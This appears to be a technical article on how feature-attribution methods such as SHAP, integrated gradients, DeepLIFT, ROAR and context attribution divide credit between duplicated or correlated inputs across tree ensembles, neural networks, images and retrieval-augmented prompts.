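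A copy test must also vary the training, because changing only the seed of a deterministic algorithm will show perfect stability whatever the method's faults. XGBoost produces the same model for every seed if it uses all the rows and columns for every tree, and 50 such models gave identical rankings. But when Caraker and colleagues kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80 per cent of the rows, 45 pairs of inputs became unstable.

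High correlation alone doesn't make the ranking of two features unstable. In the breast-cancer data, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped in 48 per cent of comparisons between models. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and their order flipped in only 2 per cent.

To find out how common the problem is, the researchers surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each dataset and examined every pair of inputs with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair, more than 10 per cent of the models ordered the two inputs differently from the majority. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 per cent) were unstable. The rate was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93 per cent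 for those with 20 or more.

A dataset needs only one unstable pair to count, and a table with hundreds of correlated pairs has many chances to contain one. Both inputs in that pair could hardly matter. The survey shows that a complete ranking is rarely reproducible in every detail, but it doesn't show that 68 per cent of datasets have an unstable *leading* input.

Instability can still change the reasons given for individual decisions. In a simulated lending system with five correlated income inputs, 43 per cent of 6,602 rejected applicants received a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models supplied the explanation.

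### How large is the first mover's advantage?

The theorem doesn't say how unequal the scores will be. For that, Caraker and colleagues add assumptions about boosting. They assume that an input's score is proportional to the number of splits that use it and that, in a model with $T$ trees, the first input chosen from a group and each other member receive

$$n_{\text{first}}=\frac{T}{2-\rho^2},\qquad n_{\text{other}}=\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,T}{2-\rho^2}$$

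splits. Dividing one by the other gives an advantage of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. The proof checker Lean confirms that the ratio follows from these assumptions, but it can't confirm that XGBoost satisfies them.

At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, the measured ratios are much smaller than the formula predicts, but at 0.5 the ratios for trees of depth 6 and 10 are larger:

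| | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.33 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees with one split | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Depth 3 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Depth 6 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Depth 10 | 2.25 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

For trees with one split, the corrected formula $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$ fits well with $\alpha$ about 0.6. Most of the correction arises because a single split of a normally distributed input captures at most $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, of its variance. The corrected ratio approaches only about 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1. At depth 3, the ratio hardly depends on correlation.

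The assumed split counts also fail for larger groups. With five inputs at a correlation of 0.5, they add up to about 2.3 splits per tree, more than a one-split tree can have. The score isn't strictly proportional to the number of splits either. In the breast-cancer data, the standard deviation of the score per split was 35 per cent of the mean for one-split trees and 66 per cent for trees of depth 6. Caraker and colleagues describe the quantitative results as order-of-magnitude predictions, and the impossibility theorem doesn't depend on them.

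### Testing one model or an average

A forest and a boosted model can both divide credit equally between a feature and its copy on average, yet give very different results in a single run. Suppose the scores for floor area and its copy always total 6, and chance gives all 6 to one of them. This random assignment happens once per model in a boosted model that settles on one column, but can happen separately in every tree of a forest. Averaging $M$ independent boosted models leaves floor area's expected score at 3 but reduces its standard deviation from 3 to $3/\sqrt{M}$.

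| Procedure | Original's score in one run | Average over runs | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One boosted model | 6 or 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of 25 boosted models | Near 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| One forest of 500 trees | Near 3 | 3 | 0.13 |
| Any of these, with every tie going to the original | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The same attribution method therefore appears to assign credit arbitrarily on one boosted model and to divide it equally on an average of 25. The analyst should report which of the two they tested. The last row shows a fault that averaging can't remove, because all the models share it. Swapping the positions of the columns would reveal it.

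The result also depends on what the analyst averages. Suppose one model gives the original and the copy contributions of 9 and −3 for a house, and another gives them −3 and 9. Averaging the signed contributions gives 3 and 3, while averaging their absolute values gives 6 and 6. The first-mover study averages signed SHAP values, while *The Attribution Impossibility* averages each model's mean absolute values. By additivity, the signed averages are the exact SHAP values of a model that averages the individual models' predictions, so an engineer who deploys that averaged model can use them to explain it. They don't explain a single deployed model, whose own scores may be 6 and 0.

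Averaging makes the gap between two exact copies small, but it doesn't settle which one scores higher. If ties break at random, the difference is as likely to be positive as negative however many models contribute, and software that sorts the columns will still put either one first half the time. The ranking becomes stable only if the analyst reports a tie. Caraker and colleagues suggest doing so when

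$$|Z|=\frac{|\bar D|}{s/\sqrt{M}}<1.96,$$

where $\bar D$ is the mean difference between the two inputs' scores across $M$ models and $s$ is its standard deviation. A small $Z$ doesn't prove that the inputs are equally important, since a few more models might reveal a difference.

When two inputs differ by $\Delta$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between models, an ensemble needs about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models to rank them correctly 95 per cent of the time. For "worst perimeter" and "worst area", that is about 120 models. The reported flip rate for this pair was 45 per cent with one model, 45 per cent with ten, 30 per cent with 25 and zero with 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because the researchers trained only 50 models, so every ensemble of 50 drawn without repetition was the same. The formula implies a flip rate of about 14 per cent at that size.

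## How neural-network attributions respond to copied inputs

A decision tree has to choose one of two identical columns at each split. A neural network can use both at once, and its output may stop responding once either has supplied enough evidence. A function that adds two inputs but never exceeds 1 shows the effect:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(1,\;x_1+x_2).$$

Let $x_2$ be a copy of $x_1$, with both equal to 1 and both baselines equal to 0. The inputs sum to 2, so a small change to either one leaves the output at 1, and both gradients are zero. Masking one input (replacing it with its baseline) lowers the sum to 1, but the output is still 1. Masking both lowers the output to 0.

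Integrated gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A fraction $\alpha$ of the way along, the sum is $2\alpha$, so each derivative is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches ½ and 0 from then on:

$$\mathrm{IG}_1=\mathrm{IG}_2=\int_0^{1/2}1\,d\alpha+\int_{1/2}^{1}0\,d\alpha=\tfrac12.$$

| Method | Original | Copy | Both treated as one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
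| Masking | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Shapley values, like integrated gradients, assign ½ to each input, because either input alone is enough to produce the full output. The two methods can differ when the inputs are unequal. At (1, 0.6), integrated gradients gives 0.625 and 0.375, while the Shapley values are 0.7 and 0.3.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network with this behaviour, called saturation, to argue for the DeepLIFT method. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity at the baseline instead of using the local slope. Here the output has risen by 1 while the sum of the inputs has risen by 2, so DeepLIFT assigns ½ to each unit of the sum, and each input scores ½.

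Gradients and masking fail on redundant inputs in different ways. For a function that returns the sum of two inputs up to a limit, both gradients are 1 at (0.9, 0). Raising the second input to 0.9 pushes the sum past the limit, where the function is flat, so both gradients drop to zero. Masking fails when the unmasked input alone keeps the output at the limit, because the score reflects only whether the masked input is necessary while the other remains.

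### Integrated gradients and exact copies

For a fixed model, integrated gradients has a property that Shapley values lack. Let $g(x,z)$ be a differentiable model of floor area $x$ and age $z$, and let $f(x,x',z)$ be a version with a copy that gives the same output whenever $x'=x$. If both floor-area columns have the same baseline, they stay equal all along the path. By the chain rule, at every point on it,

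$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial x'}=\frac{\partial g}{\partial x},\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}=\frac{\partial g}{\partial z}.$$

The group total therefore equals the original's old score, and spillover is zero. The original column gets the whole total if the model uses only that column, and each column gets half if the model averages the two. If the analyst sets different baselines for the two columns, the path includes points where the same house has two different floor areas, and the guarantee no longer holds.

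Copied inputs can also put the whole integrated-gradients path where the model has no derivative. For example, $\min(x,x')$ has a kink wherever $x=x'$, which holds along the whole path. A network can compute this function as $x-\max(0,x-x')$. Software usually takes the slope of $\max(0,\cdot)$ at zero to be zero, so integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x$. If the network computes the same function as $x'-\max(0,x'-x)$, all the credit goes to $x'$. An analyst who writes a fixed model by hand should avoid such kinks or add a little noise to the path.

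### What training does to a copied column

In a refit test, the division of credit depends on the first layer's weights. Let hidden unit $k$ multiply the original by $w_k$ and the copy by $w'_k$, and let $\delta_{ik}$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to that unit's summed input for row $i$. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}=\sum_i\delta_{ik}x_i,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w'_k}=\sum_i\delta_{ik}x'_i.$$

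The two columns are equal in every row, so the gradients for $w_k$ and $w'_k$ are equal. Gradient descent adds the same amount to both weights at each step, and the gap $D_k=w_k-w'_k$ never changes. This also holds when training on small batches. It holds with momentum or the Adam optimiser too, because they compute each weight's step from its own gradient history and the two histories match. Dropout on the inputs breaks the symmetry because it blanks the columns separately.

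Weight decay adds a pull towards zero in proportion to each weight. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, plain gradient descent gives

$$D_k(t)=(1-\eta\lambda)^t\,D_k(0).$$

Without decay, the initial gap does not shrink. If $\eta\lambda=0.0001$, about 37 per cent of it remains after 10,000 steps and almost none after 100,000.

This determines what repeated seeds should show. The predictions for real houses, and hence the course of training, depend only on the sums $w_k+w'_k$. If the initial weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the sums say nothing about the gaps. Whatever function the network learns, each column has an even chance of being ahead. The difference between their integrated-gradients scores is

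$$(x-x_0)\sum_k\bar a_kD_k,$$

where $x_0$ is the baseline and $\bar a_k$ is the output's average sensitivity to unit $k$ along the path.

In the linear house model, the original column and its copy have a total weight of 2 and together contribute 6 to the prediction. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 and training uses no weight decay, the original's score averages 3 over seeds with a standard deviation of 0.21, so the two columns receive nearly equal scores. Raising the initial standard deviation to 1 raises the score's standard deviation to 2.1. The split is then arbitrary, and one column can easily receive nearly everything, even though the data and the attribution method are the same.

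Weight decay shrinks every gap by the same factor, so the scores converge but their order doesn't change. Which column ranks first still varies randomly with the seed, even when the scores are almost equal. This agrees with the general result of Caraker and colleagues that, under symmetric training, each of two collinear inputs has a 50% chance of ranking first. They attribute the neural-network case to symmetry breaking at initialisation. For exact copies, the algebra also shows that training doesn't enlarge the initial advantage, as sequential boosting can. Reshuffling the training batches is therefore no substitute for drawing new initial weights.

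Copying a column also speeds up learning, because each training step moves the pair's combined weight twice as far as it would move a single column's. If training stops early, the network may rely more on floor area than it did without the copy. Age may then lose importance because of the training, regardless of the attribution method.

A near-copy behaves like an exact copy for a long time during training. Suppose the outcome depends on the original, which has variance 1, and the near-copy adds noise of variance $s^2$. In a linear model trained by gradient descent on half the mean squared error, the sum of the two weights settles quickly, but their difference approaches its final value at a rate of only about $\eta s^2/2$ per step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta=0.1$, most of that change takes around 2,000 steps when $s=0.1$ and around 50,000 when $s=0.02$. Until then, the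 near-copy still receives credit that it should eventually lose.

Published experiments that add a copied column to a network's training data and track how attribution splits between the copies over many seeds are hard to find, so these predictions rest on the algebra. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) measures seed-to-seed variation without copies, using interferon-β gene data. A gene's percentile rank typically has a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.11 under integrated gradients, and 0.12 to 0.16 under DeepSHAP, a method related to DeepLIFT. Unrelated rankings would give a standard deviation of 0.278. The rankings are fairly reproducible overall, but such averages could easily hide pairs of near-identical genes whose order changes randomly from seed to seed.

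### Repeated objects and neighbouring pixels

To run the test on images, the analyst pastes a second copy of an object into a photograph. A classifier that recognises a dog may stay equally confident when the analyst masks either of two identical dogs, and become unsure only when both are masked. The network doesn't need retraining, but the analyst doesn't know in advance how it uses the second dog. Because the pasted dog also hides some background, the control is an irrelevant patch of the same size in the same place.

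The expected scores depend on how the network combines evidence from different places. If it averages the evidence and the analyst explains the raw class score, a second dog adds as much as the first, and each can receive full credit. If the analyst explains the final probability, the two dogs may have to split the credit because the probability can't exceed 1. If the network takes the maximum over positions, software commonly sends the gradient to only one of the tied positions, so one dog receives all the credit.

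Neighbouring pixels are nearly identical in almost any photograph. Doubling an image's width and height by repeating each pixel produces groups of four exact copies. To keep the model fixed, the analyst can add a step before the network that averages each group back to one pixel. Integrated gradients should then give each new pixel a quarter of the original pixel's score, so summing the scores within each group should reproduce the original map.

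### Removing pixels and retraining

Masking many pixels produces images unlike any the network has seen, so a fall in accuracy may reflect the strange images and not the lost information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to separate the two. It works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
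2. Replace a chosen fraction of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
4. Compare the fall in accuracy with that from removing random pixels.

Removing pixels at random showed that images contain much redundant information. A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68 per cent of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. After the researchers removed a random 90 per cent of the pixels, retrained networks still classified 63.53 per cent correctly, while a network without retraining classified about 0.5 per cent correctly. Gradients and integrated gradients were no better than random selection at finding the pixels whose removal lowers accuracy.

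Sarpong and Commey call ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it retrains the network, which controls for strange inputs. But the retrained network can use whatever copies remain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every feature in a fully redundant set is removed, and they measure accuracy at several removal levels, hoping to see a sudden drop.

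Using several levels doesn't always produce the right ranking. In the house example, floor area alone is worth 7, age alone is worth 5, and the two together are worth 10. The table gives the worth of the remaining columns when floor area has one copy.

| Ranking, most important first | Top one removed | Top two removed | Only top one kept | Only top two kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area, copy, age | 10 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
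| Age, floor area, copy | 7 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Floor area, age, copy | 10 | 7 | 7 | 10 |

In ROAR, lower values after removal are better. Summed over both levels, the ranking with age first does best (14), although age predicts less than either floor-area column. The ranking with both floor-area columns on top comes second (15). In the reverse procedure, which keeps the top inputs and retrains, higher values are better. The third ranking does best (17), and the one with both floor-area columns on top comes last (14) because the second column adds nothing. That outcome may suit someone choosing a short list of inputs, but it penalises a method for giving identical columns equal scores.

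Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) identify another reason why good methods can fail ROAR in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first leaves those with large negative scores, which often show parts of the object that also count as evidence for another class, so the retrained network can learn from them. Ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores fixes this problem but doesn't fix redundancy, because informative pixels that the original network ignored still have low scores. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scoring pixels instead of removing them. In a version that needs less computation, they retrain only the network's final layer, so that it can't easily learn to use pixels it previously ignored.

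Researchers still rank methods with ROAR. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) supports its method by reporting that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 30 per cent after half the pixels were removed. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that, with ordinary integrated gradients, accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels were removed. On two tables of financial and census data, *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) found that the ROAR summary scores of five attribution methods were less than 0.01 apart. On a synthetic linear task where the correct attributions were known, the same methods' average rank correlations with them ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. The tasks differ, so redundancy is only one possible explanation for the near-tie under ROAR, but such a tie is weak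 evidence that two methods are equally good.

### Repeated passages in language-model prompts

Many question-answering systems search a collection of documents and put the most relevant passages into a language model's prompt, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Passages retrieved for one question tend to overlap, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out. Leave-one-out scoring removes one passage $c_i$ from the full set $C$ and records how much less probable the original answer $Y$ to question $Q$ becomes:

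$$s_i=\log p(Y\mid Q,C)-\log p(Y\mid Q,C\setminus\{c_i\}).$$

When either of two passages is enough to support the answer, removing one at a time gives both a score of zero, as removal importance does for copied columns. Shapley values instead divide the credit between the two passages.

Few studies directly test attribution with copied passages. The cleanest duplication experiment used a team of AI agents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave every agent an identical clone, and leave-one-out credit fell to zero because the clone could always do the removed agent's work.

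*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines repetition that occurs naturally in documents, such as a sentence restating a value from a chart. In 19.5 per cent of a sample of 154 questions about long documents, a needed fact also appeared outside the location the benchmark lists as correct. Human reviewers found copies that this count had missed, which suggests the true rate is nearer 30 per cent. The researchers then gave four models six pages each, always including a copy where one existed, and covered either the listed location or every known location of the fact. The table shows how many initially correct answers stayed correct.

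| Model | Questions with copies | Listed location covered | All locations covered | Facts without copies, location covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 11% |

For 41 to 56 per cent of the questions with copies, covering one location wrongly suggested that the answer didn't depend on the fact. Covering an equal area of random text changed only 4 to 10 per cent of answers. The samples are small, and the researchers selected them for the purpose. InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 also failed a preset check that masking removes the evidence, mostly because the fact was still visible somewhere. This makes the measured effect smaller, because those answers don't change under either kind of masking.

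Yuan and colleagues also tested ContextCite, which deletes random sets of text blocks and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the answer's probability. The listed block scored 10.1 on average when copies were present, compared with 32.8 for facts without copies. All locations together scored 30.6, so the credit was divided among them rather than lost. ContextCite keeps each block with probability ½, and without its lasso penalty the fit would estimate Banzhaf values. In theory, if any one location is enough, a block should keep half its score with two locations and a quarter with three, which roughly matches the observed 31 per cent. The comparison is approximate because the two groups contain different questions and the raw scores depend on answer length.

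Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) tested near-duplicate documents in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They wrote 20 questions about fictional places, so that models couldn't already know the answers, and gave each question ten documents. The first two were near-duplicates that both answered the question. In the one example they show, which used Mistral-7B, the near-duplicate placed first received the higher score, and swapping the two swapped their scores. They don't report average scores for the 20 questions.

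The reported position bias may partly be correct attribution. The value function is the probability the model assigns to its exact original wording. In the published example, the answer repeats phrases from whichever document comes first, so that document does make the wording more probable. Repeating the test with word-for-word copies, or scoring a fixed neutral answer, would separate the effect of position from that of wording. Even then, the copies may not receive equal scores, because a language model processes the second copy after the first and can treat it differently.

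A separate experiment by Nematov and colleagues used 100 real questions with ten documents each, five of them relevant. They searched exhaustively for the pair of documents whose joint removal did the most damage. With Mistral-7B, the top two documents by Shapley value matched 80 per cent of that pair on average, compared with 57 per cent for leave-one-out. ContextCite also reached 80 per cent, using 100 random subsets. Overlap between relevant documents would produce this gap between leave-one-out and the other two methods, but the researchers didn't measure the overlap.

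A model's own knowledge can duplicate information in its input, so removing the only passage that states an answer may have no effect if the model already knows it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts leave-one-out scores to detect this, labelling a passage as covered by the model's knowledge if the passage's share of the positive scores is below average. By that rule, two passages that repeat a fact the model has never seen would both score zero and wrongly get this label. Removing both together would show that the model needs at least one of them.

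When attribution decides who gets paid, how to divide credit among copies is a policy choice. *MaxShapley* (2025) values each key point in an answer by its best supporting source and divides the credit with Shapley's formula, so equally good sources share it. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) compares three rules for paying publishers of the same information: pay them equally, pay whoever reported it first, or pay only for what others couldn't provide. It also considers a game where an incomplete answer is worth nothing, so a publisher is paid only if its information completes the answer. Miscounting the publishers of a fact by one changes an equal share from $1/n$ to $1/(n\pm1)$, but in the completion game it can reduce a large payment to zero.

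## What a pass or a fail establishes

The broadest comparison of importance methods to include a copied input is in *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method*. Pries and colleagues put 468 methods through 18 tests on 28 small classification datasets. Many of the methods apply the same scoring rule to different models. The researchers left every setting at its default and allowed an hour per dataset. Four of the tests bear on copies:

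| Requirement | Passed | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a copy doesn't raise the original's score | 365 | 58 | 45 |
| Adding an uninformative input leaves the total unchanged | 92 | 369 | 7 |
| Inputs with the same role score equally | 45 | 421 | 2 |
| Column order doesn't change the scores | 172 | 288 | 8 |

The requirement about copies is easy to meet. A method fails only if adding a copy raises the original feature's score. It passes if the score stays the same, halves or drops to zero, or if the credit moves to unrelated inputs. The 365 methods that passed may therefore treat copies in opposite ways.

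The requirement of equal scores is much stricter, partly because the researchers count two scores as equal only if they differ by at most 0.01, whatever the scale. On a table with five inputs, one random forest gave a copy and its original 12.1 and 11.7 in one run, then 11.4 and 12.0 in the next. All five scores add up to about 94, so the two had to agree to within about 0.01 per cent of the total. When a method's scores add up to 1, two scores only have to agree to within 1 per cent of the total. Two other inputs with identical roles scored 17.9 and 15.2, then 17.4 and 15.6. The first scored higher both times, which may reflect a real fault, but two runs are too few to tell. In the main comparison, the researchers ran each method only once.

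The test designers' own score necessarily passes all 18 tests, because the tests check properties they had already proved for it. Methods with other aims can fail by design. MCI scores an input by its largest gain over any subset, so adding a column never lowers an existing score, and the total grows with every copy. It would fail the test that checks whether added inputs can lower a score and the test for a stable total.

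The new score is a Shapley value. It measures the worth of a set of inputs by how far knowing them shifts the target's distribution, as a fraction of the largest possible shift. In one example, three fair coin flips determine a target with eight possible values, and each flip scores 0.333. After the researchers add a copy of the first flip, the original and the copy score 0.202 each, and the other two flips score 0.298 each. The pair's total is 0.405, up from 0.333 for the first flip before it was copied, and the increase comes from the other two flips' scores.

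This spillover comes from how worth is measured. One known flip is worth 4/7, two are worth 6/7 and all three are worth 1, so the flips overlap by this measure even though they are independent. If worth were mutual information, each flip would add one bit regardless of which others were known. As shares of the total, the scores would then be 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3, with no spillover. Two correct Shapley calculations on the same table can therefore differ on whether a copy lowers the scores of inputs it doesn't duplicate.

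### Newer test suites

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) borrow the idea of unit tests from software engineering. They pair each synthetic table with a small neural network whose weights they set by hand, so that it performs one known kind of reasoning. They also train an ordinary network on the same data for comparison.

None of their tests contains a copied input. The closest uses a network that outputs "true" if any of its ten inputs is true. When several inputs are true, any one of them is enough to produce that output, and the expected answer divides the credit equally among them. On the handcrafted network, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT gave exactly this answer, while gradient times input had a mean squared error of 3.29. But unlike an original and its copy, these inputs can take different values. The test therefore covers redundancy in the function but not in the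 data, and it is redundancy in the data that makes conditional and interventional Shapley values differ.

Two studies from September 2026 take other approaches. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) try to rebuild a model's predictions from its explanation. For each input, they draw a curve of its attributed effect against its value. For a new row, they add up the readings from these curves and compare the sum with the model's prediction. They applied this to 13 real datasets and nine synthetic designs, using four kinds of model.

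The best method depended on how the inputs were related. On five designs with independent inputs, SHAP rebuilt the predictions with an $R^2$ 0.005 lower than that of partial dependence, which plots the model's average prediction as one input varies. On the real datasets, where inputs were correlated, SHAP's $R^2$ was 0.096 higher. Three synthetic designs set the correlation between inputs to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85, but none includes a duplicated input. The outcome formula also stays the same as the correlation changes, so these designs, like Hooker and Mentch's, test correlated causes rather than duplicated information.

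If a copy of the floor-area column were added, the two columns would be equal in every row, so the rebuilt prediction would depend only on the sum of their curves. Credits of 6 and 0, 3 and 3, or 9 and −3 would all rebuild it equally well. Credits of 6 and 6 would count the effect twice and, if floor area were the only input, would reduce $R^2$ from 1 to 0. The measure therefore penalises a method for preserving the full credit on both columns, and it can't detect an arbitrary division of credit between them.

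Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, derive the expected answer from the trained model's behaviour. They change one part of the input, leave the rest alone and take the change in the output as that part's true importance. Their tabular test has three inputs, none of them a copy of another. If it had two interchangeable inputs and the model needed only one of them, changing one at a time would give both a true importance of zero. A method that divided the credit between them would count as wrong. In their synthetic bird images, they partly avoid this problem by treating a bird's wings as one part and removing them together.

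### Passes that cost nothing

Under the definitions in *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method*, a method that scores every input zero, whatever the data, would pass ten of the 18 tests, including all four in the table above. Only six of the 468 methods passed more than ten tests, and 424 failed more than half of them. One of the methods that passed exactly ten is listed as "null", the name that the R library caret gives to a model that does not use its inputs.

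Measures of association between one input and the target also pass easily, but they miss effects that depend on a combination of inputs, as in the three-way sign task. One of the hardest of the 18 tests has two inputs and a hidden switch that determines which of them sets the target. An input that sets the target with probability $p$ must score $p$, and the test uses eleven values of $p$. Only five methods passed, and three of those gave both inputs a score of zero when the target was the exclusive-or of two coin flips.

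A check on the total doesn't test the individual scores. Selbæk and Hammer warn against predicting the output for a new row by averaging the summed SHAP values of nearby rows. Efficiency fixes each row's sum, so made-up individual values with the same sums would give the same prediction. For the same reason, a correct group total is not evidence that the method divided the credit properly.

General quality measures can give a faulty explanation a better score. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by known amounts and recorded how often each of six measures scored the intact version higher. Faithfulness correlation, which compares attributions with the model's response to changed inputs, did so 98 per cent of the time. Sparseness, which is higher when credit is concentrated on fewer features, did so only 35 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. In a copy test, sparseness would be higher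 for scores of 6 and 0 than for 3 and 3, even if the model used both columns equally.

An analyst can check a copy test in the same way by running it on deliberately bad methods: a constant score, a single-input association and a score that depends on column position. If the constant score passes, the analyst should add a case with one relevant and one irrelevant input, which no constant can score correctly. If the single-input association passes, the test also needs an exclusive-or case.

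### Finding the cause of a failure

Each common cause of failure has its own check:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The expected answer belonged to another question | Work out by hand what the method should give by its own definition | The observed scores match the calculation |
| Retraining changed the model | Repeat the test on a fixed function | The failure disappears |
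| The method extrapolated | Score functions that agree on all real rows but differ elsewhere | The scores differ |
| The estimate was noisy | Use more samples and more runs | The error shrinks |
| The software doesn't implement the method | Score a very simple function with an undisputed answer | The scores are wrong even there |

The hand calculation should come first because it takes little work and can make the other checks unnecessary. An analyst who expects floor area's attribution to fall from 6 to exactly 3 may see 3.17 and suspect noise, although it is the exact Shapley value when floor area and age overlap.

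The conflict test in *XAI-Units* has a similar problem. One input adds an amount $w$ to the output, and a second input, when switched on, cancels it. The expected answer is $w$ for the first input and $-w$ for the second, which assumes that the inputs are added in that order. If the cancelling input were added first, neither would change the output. Shapley's formula averages the two orders and gives $w/2$ and $-w/2$. Integrated gradients gives zero to both, so its squared error should be four times as large as Shapley's. On the handcrafted network, the reported errors were 0.175 for integrated gradients and 0.055 for sampled Shapley values. A quarter of 0.175 is about 0.044, so most of the 0.055 comes from a different convention about order.

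The tabular results of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also depend on what the expected answer measures. They compute it by lowering each input by one step of 0.01 and recording the change in the output, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Plain gradients matched this answer best, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.64 for integrated gradients. But integrated gradients explains the difference in output from a baseline, here zero, so the gap is little evidence of which method is more accurate at its own task.

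An attribution method's error can differ between handcrafted and trained networks. Lee and colleagues found that the error of integrated gradients on the "any input is true" task rose from zero on the handcrafted network to 0.034 on trained ones. They note that an imperfectly trained network may not follow the rule behind the expected answer. On the conflict task, the error fell from 0.175 to 0.060. They suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients vanish. A failure on a fixed function therefore doesn't always carry over to trained models.

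Retraining and extrapolation can also act together, as in Hooker and Mentch's random forests. For partial dependence curves, Selbæk and Hammer offer a quick warning sign of extrapolation. They give each curve its own coefficient, fit the coefficients by least squares and measure how much better the curves then reproduce the model's predictions. With independent inputs, the gain was close to zero for three of the four kinds of model and slightly negative for random forests. At a correlation of 0.85, $R^2$ rose by 59 per cent for neural networks and 38 per cent for support vector machines, but by only 7 per cent for boosted trees and 4 per cent for random forests. They suspect that smooth models extrapolate to more extreme values than trees do, but they didn't test this directly. A large gain is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove extrapolation, because any method that shrinks its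 curves too much would also produce a gain.

Noise is easiest to recognise when two methods estimate the same quantity. In *XAI-Units*, KernelSHAP had an error of 0.352 on the handcrafted "any input is true" network, and another Shapley estimator had an error of 0.010. The likelier explanation for the larger error is that KernelSHAP sampled too few subsets of the inputs, and raising the number would show whether this is correct. Lee and colleagues instead attribute KernelSHAP's poor results to its use of a linear approximation on a non-linear model, but its regression returns the exact Shapley values for any function when it includes every subset.

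Software errors are common enough to check for separately. One *XAI-Units* network has inputs that add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT should give them zero, but the version in Captum, a widely used attribution library, had an average error of 62.9. The DeepLIFT paper recommends explaining the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, and then normalising the result. When Lee and colleagues did this, the error fell to zero. Selbæk and Hammer found that the standard LIME software stores a second set of coefficients with the signs reversed, which makes it easy to read every effect backwards. They now guard against this by explaining a function known to increase and checking that the coefficient is positive.

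### From copies to correlated inputs

An exact copy has no information of its own, while real correlated inputs usually do. Suppose that the outcome is $x_1+x_2$, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$. Together they explain a variance of $2(1+\rho)$. Dropping either one and refitting costs $1-\rho^2$. The fraction of the explained variance that belongs to neither input alone is

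$$\frac{2(1+\rho)-2(1-\rho^2)}{2(1+\rho)}=\rho.$$

At a correlation of 0.7, two inputs share 70 per cent of the explained variance, and the other 30 per cent is unique to one or the other. A test with an exact copy covers only the shared part. Methods that treat copies identically can still attribute the unique part differently.

If the outcome is $x_1-x_2$, the same calculation gives $-\rho$. At a correlation of 0.7, the two inputs together explain a variance of 0.6, and dropping either one reduces this by 0.51. Each input explains more when the other is present, because subtracting one from the other removes what they have in common. This can't happen with a copy and its original, because the copy adds nothing once the original is known.

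The extreme case is a suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the outcome but helps a model by cancelling noise in another input. Imagine that an indoor microphone records a speaker plus traffic noise, and an outdoor microphone records only the traffic. The task is to recover the speaker's signal. With $s$ for the speaker and $d$ for the traffic, independent normal variables with variance 1, the inputs are $x_1=s+d$ and $x_2=d$. The outdoor recording has no correlation with the speaker, but $x_1-x_2$ recovers the speaker's signal exactly. With explained variance as the worth, and squared error for removal and permutation importance, the scores are:

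| Score | Indoor microphone | Outdoor microphone |
|---|---|---|
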